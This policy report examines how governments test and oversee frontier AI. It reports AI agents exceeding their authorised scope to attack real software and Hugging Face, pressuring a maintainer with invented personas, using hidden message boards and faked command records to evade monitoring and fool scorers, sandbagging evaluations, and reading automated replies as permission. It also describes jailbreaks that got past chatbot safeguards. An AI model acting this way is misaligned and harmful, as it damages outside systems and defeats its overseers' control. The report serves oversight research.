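A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI's researchers told it to evade monitoring. Because Astra was following instructions, the finding does not show that it sandbags unprompted. Still, a low score from such a model is now weaker evidence that it lacks a capability.

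### What ten attempts can show

The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat the test and estimate an underlying success rate. With ten attempts the estimate is rough. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives (0.30 + 0.19 ± 0.34) / 1.38, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives about 31% to 83%. A true success rate of 45% is compatible with both results.

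Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two versions directly. Together they succeeded in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would give the newer version six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

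The 6 out of 10 result alone does not establish that the newer checkpoint was stronger, but AISI had other reasons to think so. The checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Counts this small can change easily. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and in May it gave the figure as 3 of 10 without explaining the change.

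When the difference between models is large, a dozen runs can be enough to show it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

| Model | Range | Solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
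| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

These intervals cover only random variation between attempts. They leave out errors in the test itself, such as the misconfigured router, which more attempts would repeat.

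### Keeping the test contained

Evaluators run an agent inside a sandbox, a computing environment separated from their other systems. They need security staff who can watch what the agent does and stop it. In July 2026, AISI learned that its arrangements were not strict enough.

AISI ran seven models on an existing range and a new one, 122 runs in all, to compare the two ranges. It let the agents download tools from the live internet, as a human attacker could. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks, to see the models' full ability. Both choices were common in evaluations of this kind.

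On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI shut down all the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

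AISI went back through all the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures can't be treated as steady rates. Some agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left on the internet, so the runs influenced one another, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

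The test's design partly explains this behavior. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not specify how they could use the internet. Yet some agents went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

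AISI had given the agents the internet connection, so they had not broken out of the sandbox. It conceded that it had not reassessed this risk quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the runs live. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and planned an outside review by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. It ran the December test with the internet off, which protects outsiders but also removes a tool that a real attacker would have.

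This incident is good evidence for the view that capacity is the main problem. AISI is probably the most experienced government tester in the world, and it still lost track of its agents for up to three days. But its own staff caught the problem, and it published the details, including its mistakes.

### Scoring an agent's conduct

AISI scores The Last Ones by how many steps a model completes as well as by whether it finishes, which helps distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that fails at the start. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

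Neither measure shows how an agent got its result. Kapoor's warning about the flight-booking agent applies even more strongly here. In the July test, a program that checked only whether an agent had reached its target would have given full marks to one that did so by attacking an innocent software project. Evaluators have to examine transcripts of the agent's actions to find such behaviour, and AISI used automated scans and expert readers to do this. In December the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, far more than anyone could read closely, so the readers depend on the scans to find the parts they should read.

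In September AISI ran a test that focused mainly on a model's conduct. It put GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before the model's public release, with the cyber classifiers off, and checked whether Astra attacked software outside the scope of the exercise. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

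Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. A count of completed attacks doesn't record this difference, so a scorer also has to decide whether asking and then attacking is better or worse than attacking without asking.

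OpenAI's system card gives a more favourable account of Astra. It says the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and reports roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings may be right, since a model can behave better in ordinary programming and worse when someone gives it a hard hacking problem with its filters off. But a government that had only OpenAI's summary would have expected AISI's comparison to favour Astra, which is a good reason to have a tester who chooses its own scenarios.

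### When a model recognises the test

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of the September results. Astra may have detected signs that its environment was artificial and changed its behaviour. OpenAI lists the same problem, which it calls evaluation awareness, as a limitation of its own tests.

This could bias a result in either direction. A model that suspects it is being watched may behave well until it is released. But a model that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more freely, since it has no reason to expect anyone to be hurt. The July incident involved real people, but AISI's analysis found mixed evidence about whether the agent understood that, and AISI could not say when or how far it did.

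AISI has responded by reading the models' reasoning for signs that they suspect a test, and by comparing simulated behaviour with real incidents. After doing so with Astra, it concluded that the model could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. A stronger claim seems hard to justify from a simulation alone. Evaluators can make their simulations more realistic, but a more capable model may be better at noticing whatever they missed.

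### Testing the safeguards separately

The cyber tests show what a model can do with its protections off. Testing whether the public can get at that ability takes people who are good at getting around safeguards. AISI has found a way past the protections of every system it has tested. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests. The time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Although the safeguards eventually fail, a government can use this time to measure how much effort an attacker needs to defeat them.

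CAISI's 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent shows why testers should keep investigating flaws that at first seem harmless. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team found two flaws but at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

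Both institutes did this work with the developers' help. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, tested four public chatbots without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO released its report on 18 November 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* gives the report's title as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814).

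Investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the most widely used platforms and tested the versions available to consumers that spring. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to one about damage to the electricity grid. Safeguards on all four responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites to check the plans, they judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions some errors, including inaccurate maps.

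Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured how much the chatbots helped, because it had no comparison with what a person could find without one. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO also agreed it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the platforms. OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added.

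These criticisms are fair, and they weaken any claim about how much more dangerous chatbots have made the world. They weaken GAO's central finding less, because a tester has to get past a safeguard only once to prove that someone can. One company pointed out that about a third of the more than 300 prompts drew refusals and another third drew redirections towards something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh said in a video interview produced by the agency that the investigators still got what they were after, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

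Secrecy made the test realistic, but it also made the findings hard to act on. GAO withheld its prompts from the public so that nobody could copy them. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra and said that model generally refused more often and gave safer answers, but the only evidence for this is the company's own test.

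### Turning a result into a judgement

If a law required extra precautions for any model that can "compromise a well-defended company network without human help", AISI's December test of the two Astra models would not clearly show whether they met that threshold. Both models solved a hardened range every time they completed a run, but the range had automated protection and no human defenders. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly with the simulation. The models had a narrow goal and a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

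Another evaluator could reach a different verdict on the same model. Irregular, a private company, tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top tier, though it did find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Whether GPT-6 Astra crosses the imaginary threshold depends on whose targets count as well defended. People who understand both the test and the real systems it represents need to judge that, and someone with authority has to define "well defended" before the test. Otherwise a developer can respond to a bad result by arguing that the test was unrealistic, which will usually be true in some respect.

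Failures are harder still to interpret. After its April test, AISI could say that Mythos Preview was "at least" capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say what the model was incapable of doing. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy means only that it did not succeed in those attempts, with that budget and those tools. Someone with a better method might get it to succeed next month. Tests can therefore give a government good reasons to impose precautions but cannot, on their own, give it equally good reasons to lift them.

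### Which limits money would ease

AISI's evaluators concede most of these weaknesses but argue that the overall trend holds despite them. In February they estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when they dropped any single model from the data, and METR's separate data on software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. These results reasonably support the claim that models are improving quickly, but they help little with a decision about one model, where an error in one test could change the outcome.

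More money would ease some limits almost immediately. Extra attempts cost little compared with the labour of building a range. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, for example, cost $168. AISI could have run The Last Ones 42 times instead of 10 if it had set aside the budget and the staff to review the transcripts. More money would also pay for larger token allowances, live monitoring and ranges with active defenders, some of which AISI is already developing.

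The shortage of long tasks is harder to fix. METR has the same problem as AISI, since only 5 of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Without the token cap, the newest models succeed so often on AISI's short tasks that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. Longer tasks take longer to build, and several experts may have to spend days on each one to establish how hard it is for people. Engadget reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. A larger staff could build several such ranges at once, but each might be out of date soon after it was finished.

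It is much less clear that money would help evaluators tell whether a model is behaving naturally or find new kinds of failure. AISI based part of its case about Astra on knowledge of earlier incidents. It thinks it can scale up that method substantially, but calls spotting novel failures an "urgent and open technical question".

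## What governments learn only from the developers

A government usually learns of real incidents from the developer, except for accidents in the government's own tests. Much of the other information a regulator would want also usually comes from the developer.

Some of these gaps already limit the testing institutes. They can study a model with its safeguards off only if the developer supplies that version, though they then write their own findings. Outsiders learn about training data and internal test results mainly from the developer's system cards. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and a transparency report for each model they release. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures.

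Governments find it harder to learn about models that a company is still training or uses only internally. Under SB 53 a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the public sees neither, because the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests.

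Outsiders also know little about the security of a developer's research systems until something goes wrong. Even then, they rely on the developer's account unless a victim notices the problem first. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that nobody in the California or federal government can say how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but it has to know what to ask for.

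### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies will miss faults. It calls for auditors to have the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, and documents on how the developer built and tested it. The incidents of 2026 support this argument and also suggest that records of a model's actions should be a separate level of access.

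| What the outsider has | What it can check | What it still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether people can get past the safeguards on a released model | Unreleased models, and abilities behind the safeguards |
| A test version from the developer, with safeguards reduced | The least that this version can do | Other versions, and the model's conduct in the company's own work |
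| Transcripts that include the model's reasoning | What the model did and, to some extent, why | Whether the transcripts are complete |
| The weights | Which version it has, and whether further training brings out hidden abilities | How the developer uses the model, and what has gone wrong before |
| Internal systems, training records and staff | How a behaviour arose, whether security works, whether an incident report leaves anything out | Whatever the developer itself failed to record |

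GAO worked at the first level when it tested chatbots covertly, and AISI and CAISI usually work at the second. An outsider can have one level of access without having the levels above it in the table. CAISI, for example, had the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro but could not learn from them what happens inside the company. When METR, the nonprofit evaluator, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had transcripts and could question staff, but it could not run the model that did most of the damage.

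### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest chronology comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes and gave many of them access to Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, so that they could install tools without going on the internet. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to get online. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed the forbidden internet access.

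A month later, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Staff discovered the compromise the next day. They took the system offline, blocked the flaws they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood what the message board meant.

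On 8 July agents set up a new board, hiding messages in folder names, and they soon found another way onto the internet. One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters. They went from a single server to broad control of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

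Hugging Face contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its models' role came on 19 July, after the agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. The following day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and the two companies matched their evidence. OpenAI disclosed its models' role publicly on 21 July.

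OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way, so it could not have warned anyone then. But it could have told a regulator about the compromise of Artifactory on 5 July, six days before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. A regulator with the same alerts might also have missed them, but it would not have had a test schedule to keep.

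### What METR could and could not establish

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

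The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas early accounts had them breaking in to steal the answers to their test. ExploitGym estimates that nobody can exploit 30 to 40% of its targets in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks were looking for a general method of fooling the scorer. The agents also worked hard to evade a check on their transcripts that OpenAI had never implemented. A government relying on the early accounts might have told OpenAI to guard its answer keys, which would have left the impossible tasks in place.

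METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May message boards and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. A regulator deciding whether the tests could resume would need answers to most of these questions. The investigators could not run the main model, so they could not find out whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

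The records came from OpenAI as well. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 from agents that had used the main board. METR then traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their senders and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR could therefore test part of what OpenAI gave it, but it had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of some of their own commands. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, and it could not rule out subtler ones.

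Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the three people. Government inspectors would face the same problem unless they had a large staff or a trustworthy model from another source.

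OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that, except where the report notes otherwise, the removals did not matter to its conclusions. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its findings. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would trace the behaviour to its origins in training, which could take weeks or months and require deep access.

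### How long governments waited

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June Australian time. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

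OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach (some counts give 84 because they use the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email). For the first 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach, and for at least 29 more it knew but had not told the Australian government. The portal's operators had not noticed anything themselves. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

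OpenAI's email to the Australian government went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it. A law could have forced OpenAI to write sooner, but the government also needed somebody who would recognise the message as urgent.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Google confirmed in September that one of its agents had accessed an outside system in May.

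| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the government or public learned | Delay from the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | 30 July | About 3 months or more for the earliest |
| Google agent accesses an outside system | May | – | September | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI agents get online during training | By 26 May | About 26 May, one internal team | August | More than 2 months |
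| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September (agency), 24 September (public) | 83 days to the agency, 97 to the public |
| OpenAI agents take over Artifactory | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, compromise found on 5 July | August | More than a month |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 days, then 10 |

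The Hugging Face attack, the one that a victim detected, became public fastest. These are only the cases that somebody disclosed, so the typical delay could be longer, and some incidents may never become public.

### Duties to report incidents

SB 53 gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under this rule. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official, Jonathan Snow, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

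*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the four parts of the threshold. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think that exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on an assigned task, not an attack on a real company. They see the catastrophic risk requirement as the bigger obstacle to mandatory reporting.

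In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report, published 16 days after Snow spoke, describes agents faking records of their commands and researching how to delete other records. This strengthens the argument that the agents used deception, though they were trying to deceive the test's scorer, and the question of catastrophic risk remains open. A developer may therefore need the results of an investigation to know whether this law requires it to file the report that would prompt one.

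New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words, so they have the same gap. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A broader definition would have helped in some of the 2026 cases. If Australia had required notice within 15 days of discovery, it would have learned of the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. For Hugging Face, the deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. A duty to report the compromise of Artifactory, which had hurt nobody outside the company, would have helped in that case.

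Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected dangerous behaviour and security failures even when nobody is harmed. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because existing laws require developers to report little more than a date and a short summary. Somebody competent must also read the reports. Some state laws restrict sharing what developers submit about internal use, and Arnold and Llerena object that this information does little good in a state agency that cannot act on it.

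OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Albanese announced in November that reporting would become mandatory and that a new regulator would run its own evaluations and enforce penalties. However, the official recommendation is only that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

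### Whistleblowers and false statements

An employee can tell a regulator what the company has left out. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and exempts their reports from public-records requests. The attorney general may share the reports with other parts of government but must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, according to CounselStack's copy of the law.

Such a channel works best when an employee knows about a problem and disagrees with how the company is handling it. Someone at OpenAI could have been in that position over Medicare between 12 August and 10 September, and perhaps over the Artifactory alert on 27 June, when staff let the run continue. Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the Medicare problem in July, so nobody could have reported it then. Employees also have to realise that what they have seen is important. The internal team that noticed the message board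 in May may have taken it for a curiosity.

Some insiders foresee problems. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that her work there had focused partly on models hacking their way through the infrastructure around them. She left to start her own company partly because such hacking is hard to defend against. A channel for reporting violations may not be built to handle a concern like hers, which was about a future risk.

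SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This does not help when a company stays silent or has not noticed a breach, and these two situations account for most of the delays in the table. The ban would help more during an investigation. OpenAI told METR that its transcripts were unredacted, and METR could not independently confirm this. The same assurance would deserve more trust if it were made to a public official, with a heavy fine for lying.

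An enforcer still needs evidence that a statement is false, and the company holds much of it. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### Inspectors on site

In some other industries, regulators work on site instead of waiting for reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They watch the work, walk around the site and read the operator's records of faults. American bank supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, who can read internal documents and question managers about risks the bank has not made public.

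A resident inspector at OpenAI with access to security alerts could have objected on 27 June, and again before the tests restarted on 7 July. METR's visits suggest that such access is practical, since OpenAI's researchers explained their data, provided more on request and let outsiders read raw transcripts, all during an emergency. But METR arrived after the attack and by invitation. If a company pledged to embed evaluators, they would arrive earlier, though still on the company's terms.

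The comparison has limits. A nuclear inspector works from detailed rules on how a plant should run, and nobody has written the equivalent for a research cluster with tens of thousands of agents. An AI inspector would also need computing power and a way to search millions of records. Even then, inspectors can find a problem without getting it fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough. The same might happen with AI inspectors who could report problems but not require developers to fix them.

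Inspectors who spend years at one company may come to share its views. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors partly for this reason. Rotation would be harder at AI companies because few people could do the job, and many of them would have worked for an AI company or hope to.

### Secrets, security and burden

Developers have reason to resist deeper access, because transcripts and training records can reveal how a company built its model and would be very valuable to a rival. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of its models' reasoning and withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. But METR's staff had read the originals on OpenAI's premises, so OpenAI restricted what they could publish far more than what they could read. A regulator could work the same way if the law bound its staff to secrecy, though the public would then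 have to trust the regulator instead of the developer.

A stronger objection to giving governments model weights is that a second copy gives thieves another place to steal them from, and an agency may guard it less well than the developer does. Inspectors can avoid this by working on the developer's machines, but then the developer controls the equipment they use to check on it. The 2026 incidents also make it harder for developers to argue that weights are safer on their own systems. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a computing cluster in its research environment.

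Filling in a long form would also take up security staff's time in the first days after a breach, when they should be stopping the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the emergency is over, with routine periodic reports for less urgent matters. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched billions of past runs. A company that never ran such a search would have had nothing to report and would have avoided the criticism. Australia may offer some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That would reward developers for reporting what they find. To make them search, a government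 would have to set a minimum legal standard for how developers monitor their agents and send someone to check that they meet it.

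## Staff, pay and budgets

To check how a developer monitors its agents, a government needs staff who can recognise poor monitoring. In 2026 Britain's AISI had more such staff than the European Commission's AI Office and apparently more than CAISI in the United States. Exact comparisons are hard because the available counts come from different dates and cover different things.

### Counting the money and the people

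FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* puts the 2026 budget of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, at $1.85 billion. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million of this on AI. CAISI's funding is about 0.5% of NIST's budget.

Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its own funding as £66 million a year, or about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound. That is 5.9 times CAISI's funding with the loan, which matches Transformer's "almost six times", and 8.9 times its funding without the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety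 are reporting to the White House* (2026), a copy of the Associated Press report, leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The loan explains most of the difference between the two estimates, and the small remainder may come from the exchange rate.

CAISI may have to repay its loan from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF). MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the fund has preferred full repayment since May 2025, though it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity and technology projects. If CAISI repays in full, the loan only lets it spend money from later years sooner, so $10 million is the better guide to what it can afford.

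Published staff figures for the AI Office differ because they count different groups. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* cites a reply to parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who put the staff at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In August, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gave a total of about 145 but only about 35 people supervising the most powerful models, an estimate by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet (some accounts say 36). Virkkunen was counting the whole unit, so the two figures could both be right if some of its staff do other work.

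AISI's latest staff total is from August 2025, when it had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By June 2026, AISI's website listed more than 100 technical staff. Transformer later estimated that AISI has over three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI at about 80 people at most.

| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
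|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 80 at most (implied, July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | About 145 (August 2026) |
| Technical staff | – | More than 100 (June 2026) | Most of the safety unit (mid-2026) |
| Staff on frontier models | – | – | About 35 (estimate, August 2026); over 40 in the safety unit (mid-2026) |
| Annual money | $10m, or $15m with the loan (fiscal 2026) | £66m, about $89m (June 2026) | €46.5m, possibly not a yearly figure (September 2025) |
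| Pay range | Federal scales, with a usual ceiling just under $200,000 (2026) | £65,000–145,000, about $88,000–196,000 (June 2026) | About $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed (September 2025) |

### What $10 million buys

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pay scale gives a realistic cost per head for this kind of work in government. Its June 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offers £105,000 to £115,000 at Level 5, the middle of five grades. AISI also pays 28.97% of that grade's £58,040 base salary into a pension, which adds about £16,800. Someone in the middle of the range therefore costs about £126,800, or $171,000.

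At that rate of pay, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 58 people, with nothing left for payroll taxes, offices or computing. At AISI's top grade, it would pay for 44. Transformer reports that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. At $1 million each, the appropriation would pay for ten people.

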